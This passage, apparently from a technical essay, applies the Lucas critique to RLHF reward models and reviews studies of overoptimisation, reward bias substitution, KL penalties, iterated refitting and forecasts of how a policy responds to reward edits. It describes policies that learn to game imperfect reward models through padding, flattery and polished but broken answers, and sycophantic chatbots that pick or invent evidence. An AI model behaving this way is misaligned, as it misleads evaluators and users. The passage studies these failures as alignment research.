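In both groups the optimal prediction is wrong about the share who approve, but it makes users more alike and therefore easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* calls this steering, as opposed to learning. Steering keeps users in the first group as they were and gets nearly all of those in the second to like flattery. "Optimal" here means most accurate after allowing for the model's own effects. It reflects what is good for users only if someone builds that into the measure of error.

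Refitting converges in this example because a change in s changes approval by only half as much. The general theorem requires the data's sensitivity to the model to be less than γ/β. Here γ is a lower bound on the loss's curvature in the model's parameters, and β is an upper bound on how fast the loss's slope changes with the data. For squared error in this example, γ/β is 1. If approval changed by more than s did, refitting could move to an extreme or oscillate.

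*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that when predictions affect only outcomes, one can always efficiently find a predictor that stays accurate on average after people respond, even across many subgroups. But its squared error can be as high as that of any alternative, and it can explain none of the variation between individuals. For reward models, this means agreement between predicted and actual ratings after deployment is weak evidence that the system is working well.

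### What remains without foresight

Lucas's firms try to predict next year's prices, but evaluators have little reason to predict how the policy will change. Their pay doesn't normally depend on what the policy writes next month, and they may not know that it has changed. Firms also see published price figures eventually, while an evaluator who approves a broken program may never find out that it was broken. Some evaluators do look ahead, such as users who give ratings strategically to push a chatbot towards behaviour they want, but most react late or not at all.

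Late reactions can still change the relation a reward model has learned. Suppose evaluators do get feedback, and correct half their remaining error after each batch. Their judgements of padded answers are too high by 1.6 at first, then by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The old reward model, which still gives 0.8f, predicts their judgements less accurately at each step. If policy updates introduce a new trick every few batches, the evaluators may never catch up.

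*Adaptive Expectations, Underparameterization and the Lucas Critique* examines a similar case in economics. People don't know the true process behind what they are forecasting, so they use a simple rule based on past errors and tune it to suit their circumstances. The critique still applies to monetary policy for a range of processes, because a new government policy changes the best setting of the rule. In some regimes, though, small policy changes don't change that setting, and the critique does not apply. Lucas's objection can therefore hold even when people lack full foresight, but not in every case.

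Lucas's remedy is harder to apply if evaluators learn slowly and from patchy feedback. Developers then cannot use rational expectations to calculate how evaluators will respond, and need evidence about how these particular people learn. If evaluators never react to the policy, only Haavelmo's problem of low autonomy remains.

### Would telling evaluators help?

Lucas advised governments to announce their rules. The nearest equivalent here would be to tell evaluators that training has optimised the outputs for approval. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies a related question with a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user. The user repeatedly states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and a chatbot replies each time with a piece of evidence. Some fraction of the time, the chatbot picks or invents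 the evidence that best supports the opinion she just stated.

A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds on a claim by 1.5 for each item that supports it. If she starts from even odds, she becomes more than 99% confident in a false claim once she has seen twelve more items for it than against it. When the chatbot always flatters, this happens in half of the simulated conversations. A user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her, and estimates how often, becomes this confident in a false claim less often, but she remains at some risk even if the chatbot selects only true facts.

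Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor influences a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. This incriminates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, so the judge convicts everyone incriminated. Her estimates of the probability of guilt are correct, but she convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

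The result for informed users is easy to overstate. If a user's beliefs about how chatbots behave are right, probability theory implies that she will become 99% certain of something false in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the chatbots she expects to meet. Real people are less careful. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people became more sceptical when they noticed sycophancy, while others accepted it or even liked it. They also describe two men who suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but still became more delusional.

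If telling evaluators works, they go from missing the padding to discounting it, which improves their judgements but also makes the old reward model worse at predicting them. Developers would therefore have to collect new comparisons after the announcement. They also usually have less to announce than a government, which can publish its tax rule because it wrote it. Developers choose the reward but find out later which tricks the policy has learned. An evaluator given only a general warning that outputs may be misleading doesn't know whether to subtract 2 points for padding or look for a hidden bug, and may mark down careful answers as well.

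## Why accuracy on held-out comparisons does not show that a reward model is safe to optimise

Developers usually test a finished reward model on some of the comparisons they collected but held out of training. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output that evaluators preferred. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench measure accuracy in the same way on a fixed collection of prompts and outputs, called the audit distribution. After optimisation, the policy produces different outputs, called the policy-induced distribution. Accuracy on the audit distribution therefore provides much less evidence about the optimised policy than one might expect. It still provides some, so Lucas's argument that a good fit to past data is no evidence about a new government policy applies here in a slightly weaker form.

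In the earlier example with a vague answer A, a correct answer B and a polished but broken answer C, the reward model's only mistake was to prefer C to B. The reference policy wrote C 10% of the time, so this mistake affects one in seven of the pairs in which one answer really is better. The reward model is therefore 86% accurate on these pairs, yet strong optimisation against it left hardly any correct answers.

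Now suppose the reference policy writes C only 1% of the time and A 69%. The same reward model is then 98.6% accurate. At β = 0.2, the optimised policy writes C 83% of the time, and the average true value falls from 0.30 to 0.17. The reward model scores C one point above B, which at this β multiplies the odds of C relative to B by 148. The optimised policy therefore writes C more often than B unless the reference policy writes C at least 148 times less often than B. Misranking a response that rarely comes up in testing barely affects accuracy, but optimisation can still make that response common.

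Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in a 2025 paper subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is the gap between the policy developers get and the best one they could have had. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as showing that limiting a reward model's average error does not, in general, guarantee low regret. A KL penalty does not remove the problem when the optimised policy concentrates on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

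### How well accuracy predicts the resulting policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) directly measured how a reward model's accuracy relates to the results of optimising against it. (This is not the Wen who studied misled evaluators.) They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each, and optimised a policy against every one. They treated each reward model in turn as the true value and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the copy's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement in true value its policy achieved.

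The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. The experiment also probably overstates how well accuracy predicts the resulting policy, because random label errors produce reward models that differ mainly in how often they are wrong. Real reward models also differ in which errors they make, and this mattered a great deal in the experiments with faulty checkers.

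Testing on outputs from the model that developers are about to optimise raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. The quality of the test outputs mattered more than which model produced them. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the pairs compared very good outputs with middling ones, and for best-of-n when they compared middling outputs with poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO optimises more aggressively, so mistakes about very good outputs matter more.

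Studies of real reward models have often found a weaker relation between accuracy and the results of training. *R-Align* (2026) looked at reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, the correlation was 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22. On the first of these, a stricter score that also took the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of training. The correlation for accuracy was low partly because all the reward models were between 73% and 76% accurate on that benchmark. But developers choosing among good reward models will often find that their accuracies are this close.

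In *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores roughly predicted PPO results among weak reward models, but reward models that scored about 50 or higher all produced similarly good policies. When the reward model and the policy came from different base models, results were worse, and even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite a small comparison by Hamish Ivison and others in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the worst of four policies, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

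Accuracy also counts all wrong rankings as equally bad. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some do no harm to training and a few help. Versions of accuracy that account for these differences usually correlated better with the final policy's performance, though the correlation could still be weak.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but affects the policy in the same way as halving β. In the three-answer example, that can be enough to turn an improvement into a loss. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) treats the spread of scores as a separate property for this kind of reason, and compares reward models that differ in both spread and accuracy.

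Better benchmarks may help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores are much more closely related to best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, is more doubtful about general-purpose benchmarks, because an output that is good for one organisation's application may be bad for another's.

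### A feature's weight depends on the outputs

Developers often find that a reward model favours a superficial feature, most often length, and try to remove the bias. Lamparth and colleagues ask whether a held-out test can show that the correction worked. They regress a reward model's scores on a list of features over the audit outputs, and use each feature's coefficient to measure the model's reliance on that feature. The coefficient depends on both the reward model and the outputs, so it can change while the reward model stays the same.

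Suppose a reward model exactly copies the earlier evaluators, who scored an answer as L − 0.1L², with L in hundreds of words. On an audit distribution of answers averaging 200 words, the best-fitting straight line of score against length has a slope of 0.6. A developer who regards this as a bias subtracts 0.6L from every score, which reduces the slope on those answers to zero. On answers averaging 700 words, the same correction changes the slope from −0.4 to −1.0, more than doubling the penalty for length.

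Real corrections can behave similarly. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method by Zeyu Huang and others that fits a curve relating score to length and subtracts it from the scores. They tested it on five reward models, each used to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best answer involves comparing only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the reward models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

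The quality of the chosen answers improved slightly for two reward models, fell slightly for two others, and did not clearly change for the fifth. A second published method, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, improved the results for four of the five. So corrections can work, but the pooled correlation did not reliably show which ones had worked.

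### Penalising length

A correction can also push the policy towards a different superficial feature. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Correcting for length, for example, is likely to push the policy towards confidence, because hedging takes extra words and earlier studies found that reward models score more confident answers higher.

To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, against an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. They sampled four answers per prompt and subtracted λ points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) it contained. They ran the training with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

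| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

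The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the model showed no side effects on MMLU. But on TriviaQA it became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left all of these figures close to where they started, so the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

The size of the damage is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and at λ = 4 the shifts in confidence and accuracy are of borderline statistical significance. All twelve runs used the same language model, reward model and set of prompts.

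This may also not have been substitution. Average confidence rose by only four points, and sounding more confident does not by itself make a model less accurate, so the penalty could have reduced accuracy separately. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the score came to depend more on confidence as the policy changed. The experiment is stronger evidence that a correction can do harm its usual tests miss than that substitution caused the harm.

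### Why no score on the audit distribution can settle it

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether the optimised policy's true value rises or falls, and by whether the policy also shifts on some other spurious feature, meaning one that does not itself affect true value. They prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish these categories.

The proof describes each output by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. True value is accuracy alone. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. Among the audit outputs, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

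The reference policy's outputs have the same means and variances, but length may be correlated with confidence or accuracy. For normally distributed outputs, the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Rewarding length therefore also shifts confidence by the correlation between length and confidence, divided by β, and shifts accuracy in the same way. The correction undoes both shifts. With β = 1, four different reference policies give these results:

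| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true value | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, not negatively as they are here, so confidence falls. The argument still works because the definition counts a shift in either direction, but it seems odd to say that a policy has substituted one bias for another when both have shrunk.

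The reward model, the correction and the audit outputs are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them is the same too. This applies to accuracy and to any more elaborate benchmark, even if the testers know the true value of every audit output. Only the reference policy differs between rows, and the audit does not use it.

The proof assumes that the test ignores the reference policy, and a sceptic could say this makes the result obvious. If the audit outputs come from the reference policy and the testers know β, they can weight each output by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. But the estimate is unreliable if optimisation favours rare outputs. When C has a probability of 1%, a sample of 50 outputs will contain no example of it about 60% of the time. Tests also often ignore the reference policy in practice, because public benchmarks typically use outputs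 from a mixture of other models, and developers use the scores to choose reward models for many different policies.

### What testing would be enough, and what it costs

Lamparth and colleagues also have a positive result, which is that testers can identify the category by optimising one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then comparing the two policies on average true value and on the average of each listed spurious feature. This is nearly true by definition, because the same comparisons define the categories, but it is still useful as a standard for published work.

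None of the 30 published works on corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed met this standard. Five showed true value falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests. Twelve reported better policies but gave too little information about other features. The remaining thirteen either did not isolate the effect on true value or did not measure it. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's outputs. Many of these corrections may work well, but the published evidence can't rule out that they replaced one bias with another.

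The researchers recommend that future work use best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two reference policies from different model families. Testers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and report the spread of scores before and after the correction. A test that finds no problem would apply only to the features tracked.

The test needs only modest computing for small models, since two reference policies require only four optimised ones. Measuring true value is harder. Reliably detecting a 15-point fall in accuracy, like the one on TriviaQA, takes roughly 180 graded answers per policy by the usual sample-size formula, and detecting a 5-point fall takes about 1,600. TriviaQA has an answer key, but someone has to judge advice or essays, and optimisation may have made these more misleading, like the broken programs that students approved. This is still much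 less work than replacing the reward model with people, because a test needs only an average over a sample, while training needs a score for every output.

A second reward model can sometimes provide a cheaper way to check a policy. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly to be harmless refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used to train the policies scored these refusals highly, while a second reward model that was not used in training gave them low scores. This disagreement revealed the problem, but agreement would not have ruled one out, since two reward models trained on similar data may share the same errors.

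### Accuracy as a way to rank reward models

Developers could reply that they mostly use accuracy to choose among reward models, so it only has to rank them roughly correctly. The evidence partly supports them. The Kendall correlations reported by Wen and colleagues imply that the more accurate of two reward models leads to the better policy about 83% of the time for best-of-n and 73% for PPO, compared with 50% by chance. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), one reward model agreed with human judgement 81.2% of the time and another 75.6%. Policies trained against them averaged 40.9 and 38.2 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 and 31.6 for policies trained against two older reward models.

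So accuracy is a sensible way to discard poor reward models, especially when they share a base model with the policy. It is less useful for choosing among good ones, and doesn't show how hard developers can safely optimise against the one they choose. In the example where C has a probability of 1%, the reward model is 98.6% accurate at every β. Optimising with β = 0.25 raises the average true value from 0.30 to 0.35, but optimising with β = 0.2 lowers it to 0.17.

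## Small steps, refitting and forecasting the optimiser's response

Developers who have only a reduced-form relation can still use it if they keep the policy within the range where the relation holds, refit it as the policy moves, or predict how the policy will respond to a given reward. Economists have long used small steps and refitting. Predicting the response is harder for them because they have to guess how people will react, whereas developers can sample from the system they are about to train.

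### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty discourages the new policy from doing things that the reference policy rarely does. If the reference policy does something with probability q, a policy that always does it can have a KL divergence as low as log(1/q). A KL divergence of 10 therefore allows a policy to always do something the reference policy does once in 22,000 attempts. Raising the frequency of a broken answer from 1% to 50% takes a KL divergence of only 1.6.

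The KL penalty depends on how rare an output is, regardless of how bad it is, so it works well against gibberish. Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for high-scoring nonsense and found a string that scored about two points above a chatbot's usual answers, but the chatbot's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would gain only about 0.02 points on average. Flattering openings and subtle bugs are much more common in ordinary outputs, so a policy can produce far more of them with little penalty. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training against imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

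The right KL limit also depends on the reference policy. In the example with a vague, a correct and a polished but broken answer, suppose the reference policy produces the broken one 10% of the time. Optimisation then begins to do net harm at a KL divergence of 0.9. If the reference policy produces it 1% of the time, net harm begins at 2.9. With the same reward model, a limit of 2 would therefore be safe in the 1% case but would reduce average true value from 0.30 to about 0.05 in the 10% case.

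### Interventions too small to change people's minds

The economic counterpart is a change in government policy too small to make people suspect a new regime. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when an adviser could safely ignore the Lucas critique. In their model, the money supply follows one of two rules, with average growth of about 3% or 13% a year. People see how fast money grows but not which rule is in force, so they keep updating their beliefs about the rule. The adviser has a simple linear model that is correct for the slow-growth rule. It captures what Leeper and Zha call the direct effects of an intervention, but not the effects of people coming to believe that the rule has changed.

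Leeper and Zha divide the direct effect by its usual standard deviation and call an intervention modest if the result is well below 2. The table gives both effects on output after four years, in these units. It also gives the KL divergence, which is not in the original. We can calculate this by assuming that each intervention moves the average of the monthly shocks without changing their spread. The divergence is then half the sum of the squared monthly shocks.

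| Monthly shock to money growth | KL divergence | Direct effect on output | Effect of changed beliefs on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 2.7 | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 2/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 10.7 | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 8 standard deviations for 4 months, then none | 128 | 0.22 | −0.17 |

The last two interventions have the same total size. The sustained one gradually convinces people that the rule has changed, and the effect of their new beliefs cancels the boom the adviser predicted. The brief one alarms people for a few months, but they then return to their old beliefs, and little of either effect remains after four years. An adviser who cared only about the next few months would have more reason to worry about the brief one.

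The KL divergence puts these two in the opposite order, which matters because economists now use it for the same purpose. Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), in *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs*, generalise Leeper and Zha's idea with a measure of a scenario's plausibility based on KL divergence. This is a reasonable measure of how surprising a scenario is, but not of whether it would cause a lasting change of belief.

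A KL penalty also tends to allow small, persistent changes. The KL divergence is the average amount by which one output raises an ideal observer's log odds that the policy has changed. Suppose it is 0.05 per answer. One answer is then almost no evidence, but a hundred raise the log odds by 5 on average, which takes even odds to about 150 to 1. A paid evaluator who sees a few answers may never notice that the policy now opens with a compliment slightly more often, while a daily user has many chances to notice and start discounting the compliments. Real users are much less observant than an ideal observer, so they may take longer to notice.

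The KL penalty therefore limits how far outputs move, without taking evaluators into account. Leeper and Zha's statistic limits how unusual the results look, which is a rough guide to whether people will revise their beliefs. Neither limits the error in the fitted relation. Leeper and Zha's adviser has a correct model of the current regime, but a reward model may misjudge some outputs even before the policy moves.

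Leeper and Zha's statistic can also give false alarms. When they used two rules closer to American experience, with average money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, the sustained intervention still failed the test, with a direct effect of 3.3 standard deviations on output. But changed beliefs altered output by only 0.06, because people had little reason to think the rule had changed.

The test gave some unexpected results for the Federal Reserve. In September 1990 the Fed's main interest rate was 8.2%. Keeping it there for four years would have required a growing series of surprises, because the Fed normally adjusts the rate as the economy changes. The direct effects on output and unemployment came to about 7 standard deviations. An intervention can also be modest by this test and still have a large effect. Raising the rate to 8.7% in October and 8.95% for the next three months stayed within 1.5 standard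 deviations, but it raised the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 to 53%, compared with 27% for the path the rate actually took.

Optimisation tends to go past this limit. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) accept that forecasts based on unexpected interest-rate changes are sensible for modest interventions over short horizons. But when they calculated the best path for American interest rates from the start of 2006, they found that following it would have taken large surprises for several quarters in a row, which they acknowledge makes it less credible that people would keep being surprised. A forecast can therefore be reliable for the changes officials usually consider but not for the one that optimisation selects.

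### Refitting as the relation drifts

Lucas noticed that economic forecasters did not behave as if their equations were stable. They rarely used data from before 1947, re-estimated important equations often, and lowered an equation's constant if its recent predictions had been too high. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a formal method with the same features. It assumes that the parameters wander at random:

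θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ε(t+1)

Here ε is a random step, independent of all earlier steps. The best forecast gives recent observations the most weight. It can be accurate for the next quarter and worthless for the distant future, because the steps accumulate. If each step has a standard deviation of 0.05, the total change in θ has a standard deviation of 0.05 after one period, 0.2 after sixteen and 0.5 after a hundred. Lucas used this to explain how the models he criticised could forecast so well.

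AI developers refit in a similar way when they collect comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. In the padding example, this corrects for uneven padding by lowering the slope from 0.8 to 0.2. But if the policy pads every answer equally, and both answers in each new pair come from that policy, evaluators never see a padded answer beside an unpadded one. The slope then stays at 0.8, and the next round of training rewards padding as much as the last. If developers instead drew each pair at random from an equal mixture of old and new answers, the slope of the best-fitting straight line would fall to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 1), or about 0.44.

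In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process with a fixed gold model as the judge. Gao and colleagues had also used a fixed gold model, but for a single round. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the main reward models 70 million. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts.

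Refitting helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences for every way of combining the comparisons, as long as each round restarted from the reference policy. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant tested.

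Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, and restarting the policy from the reference policy each round, worked best. Training on only the latest comparisons, or on a constant-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. Averaging the successive reward models was also less effective than pooling the data, although it came close with larger reward models.

This is the opposite of Cooley and Prescott's advice to give old data less weight, probably because the gold model's preferences never change. An old comparison is therefore as correct as a new one and still helps to rule out earlier tricks. If human evaluators had learned to discount padding, some old comparisons would be out of date, and developers would have to weigh that against the benefit of more data. Wolf and colleagues tested how well refitting works when the policy changes, but not when the evaluator's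 preferences change. Both responses in each pair also came from the same policy, so they did not test the mixed pairs that would reveal uniform padding.

### Lucas's objections to relying on slow drift

One could ignore the long run, refit often, and hope that the relation changes too slowly to matter between refits. Lucas thought many practical economic advisers were implicitly doing this, and he had two objections.

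Some changes in government policy make the behavioural parameters θ jump immediately. If the government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge, households know that their long-run income has hardly changed, so they immediately start spending a larger share of their after-tax income. A forecast based on last quarter's behaviour is wrong from the first day.

Reward models are exposed to this in two ways. Evaluators may change their judgements abruptly when someone tells them about a trick. The policy can also move a long way between refits, as it did in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment. But developers decide how long each round lasts and can test a policy before releasing it, so they can avoid most of the jumps from the policy, though not those from evaluators.

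Lucas's other objection was that slow changes still do harm that short-run forecasts leave out. Econometric Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed. An adviser who considered only the next few quarters would have counted the early gain in output and missed the later loss.

Wolf and colleagues found much the same when each round continued from the previous round's policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy accumulated, and policies that had overoptimised in one round were hard to recover in the next. The average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same method of sampling comparisons, results improved in every round when the policy restarted from the reference policy. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and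 its final policy gave steady improvement on average, but couldn't recover the most overoptimised runs.

Restarting, which governments can't do, removes this delayed harm from the policy, but it doesn't undo changes in users. If they have become used to flattery, for example, refitting only adjusts the reward model to their new tastes. Lucas's second objection therefore still applies in full to a deployed system that affects what people believe or like.

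### Calculating how the policy will respond

A developer who plans to change a reward model can sample answers from the current policy and score them with both the old and new models. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, a November 2026 paper by Zixiao Wang and colleagues, gives a rule for turning these scores into a forecast:

change in a feature ≈ κ × Cov(feature, change in score)

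A feature is anything measurable in an answer, such as its length or the number of headings. The covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. It is positive if answers with more of the feature gain more from the new reward model. The rule works because one small step of training multiplies each answer's probability by roughly exp(η × score), up to a constant, where η is the step size. This shifts the average of any feature by about η times its covariance with the score. Early in training, κ is roughly η times the number of steps. If training reached the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem, κ would be 1/β.

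For example, suppose the current policy is equally likely to write each of these four answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Headings | Length in hundreds of words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The averages are 2 headings, 300 words and a change in score of 0.75. For headings, the products of the deviations are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so the covariance is 1.5. For length, measured in hundreds of words, they are 1.5, 0, 0 and 2.5, so the covariance is 1. If κ is 0.5, the rule predicts 0.75 more headings and 50 more words per answer. If the old scores were all equal, multiplying each answer's probability by exp(0.5 × change in score) would add 0.74 headings and 54 words, so the approximation is good for a change of this size.

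A more traditional economic forecast would start from prices. The price of a feature is how much the score falls when someone deletes that feature and changes nothing else in the answer. Suppose the new reward model gives one more point for every four headings than the old one did, and the fourth answer's other extra point is due to its length. The price of a heading has then risen by 0.25. Multiplying this rise by the variance of headings (4) and by their covariance with length (2) gives 1 and 0.5, so the forecast is only 0.5 more headings and 25 more words. This forecast accounts for the fact that longer answers have more headings, but omits the score's direct dependence on length.

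Zixiao Wang and colleagues tested both forecasts on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They made eight edited reward models that differed in how much they valued headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. A ninth was a placebo, retrained to keep the original values. They calculated the forecasts first, then continued training six policies against each of the nine reward models, making 54 runs of 200 steps. Two of the edits made answers so long that many hit the length limit, and the researchers excluded these two edits under a rule they had set beforehand.

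The remaining six edits and four formatting features gave 24 forecasts, 20 of which had the same sign for all six starting policies. The covariance rule and the price forecast both predicted the direction of all 20 correctly. The covariance rule explained 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the price forecast. Almost all of this gap came from length, where the covariance rule explained 84% and the price forecast 7%. The price forecast was better for headings, explaining 87% compared with 71% for the covariance rule.

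These percentages somewhat overstate how well the covariance rule predicts, because the researchers chose a value of κ for each feature after seeing the results. When they replaced the original reward model with three better ones and kept the same values of κ, the rule still explained 66% of the change and got all seven stable directions right. This is stronger evidence that developers could use the rule before training, though all of these runs used the same small policy.

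In 18 further runs, the researchers varied the KL penalty. Quadrupling its coefficient, β, had little effect on how fast the policy first responded to a higher reward for formatting. It reduced the eventual increase from 7.4 to 3.9 formatting elements per answer, whereas the exact solution would cut the increase to about a quarter. A KL penalty therefore mainly affects where a policy ends up, and real training may stop well short of the exact solution.

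### Why the forecast of quality expired first

Developers care more about true value than about headings. The same rule can forecast the gap between the reward model's score and a gold score if the gap replaces the feature. Here, the gold score was the average of the scores from two stronger reward models. For each of the six edits, the table shows the forecast covariance and the actual change in the gap, in standard deviations of the scores and relative to the placebo.

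| Headings | List markers | Summaries | Forecast covariance | Change at steps 20–30 | Change at steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher value | Lower value | Higher value | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Higher value | Lower value | Lower value | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| Higher value | Higher value | Higher value | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Higher value | Higher value | Lower value | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
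| Lower value | Lower value | Lower value | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| Lower value | Higher value | Lower value | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits correctly except for one adjacent pair, a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end, the correlation was −0.77, and the edit in the last row, which had looked best, was the worst. A short trial run would not have helped, because the actual order at step 25 was nearly the reverse of the order at step 200. Most of the late change came from a falling gold score, while the original reward model's score hardly moved.

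The three better reward models did not have this problem. The gap fell under all of them, and its order matched the forecast both early and late. The reversal may therefore be more of a risk for edits that target particular features than for general improvements. In the experimental edits, the gap grew most where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, and the policy moved furthest when the edit made headings less valuable. A later test checked whether this distance explained the reversal. The policy again moved further after the value of headings was cut, but the gold score did not fall in line with the distance, so the cause of the reversal is still unclear.

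Part of the explanation is probably that the covariance itself changes as the policy moves. In the later test, the researchers recalculated it after 400 steps. With β at 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting after a price cut had doubled. With β at 0.005, it had changed sign, so the edited reward model now encouraged formatting relative to the placebo. Only the policy's answers had changed, since the two reward models were the same as before. The covariance is therefore a reduced-form quantity too. It describes the incentives a policy faces near its current outputs, so developers have to recalculate it as training proceeds.

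Forecasting the gap also requires a judge without the reward model's blind spots, at least for a sample of answers. The rule covers only the policy's response, so it doesn't predict whether evaluators will learn to discount a new habit. Developers still have to guess or measure that, much as economists do.

The range in which a reduced form can be trusted therefore depends on what developers want to predict. In these experiments, a forecast from the starting point still worked for headings and length after 200 steps, but the forecast ranking of edits by their effect on the gap had already reversed. A limit on KL divergence or training steps can't account for this difference by itself. Developers can extend the range with fresh comparisons, but they need to measure true value on a policy's own outputs to find out whether it is still inside that range.

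## What a structural reward model would have to contain

Developers have to keep refitting a reward model because its score combines several things that can change separately. A structural reward model would describe each of them on its own:

Value = what the output's actual features are worth to people

Judgement = what an evaluator expects the value to be, given what they see and what they believe about the policy

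P(A chosen over B) = Φ(judgement of A − judgement of B)

Outputs = how the policy responds to being scored

The function Φ converts the difference between two judgements into a probability. A relation can be structural only with respect to particular changes, so the modeller also has to state which changes each part should hold under.

| Part | Should survive | Could break under |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A new policy, or evaluators learning a trick | A change in people's tastes |
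| Beliefs | A new policy, if the model covers how evaluators learn about it | New tools for checking outputs |
| Choice | A new mix of outputs | Different pay, time limits or instructions |
| Response | A new score | A new base model or training algorithm |

Marschak's Maxim implies that developers need to model only the parts that their question involves. For example, if evaluators can check everything, their judgement equals value, so developers don't need to model evaluators' beliefs. Existing attempts each model one or two parts and hold the rest fixed.

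### Random utility as a structural model

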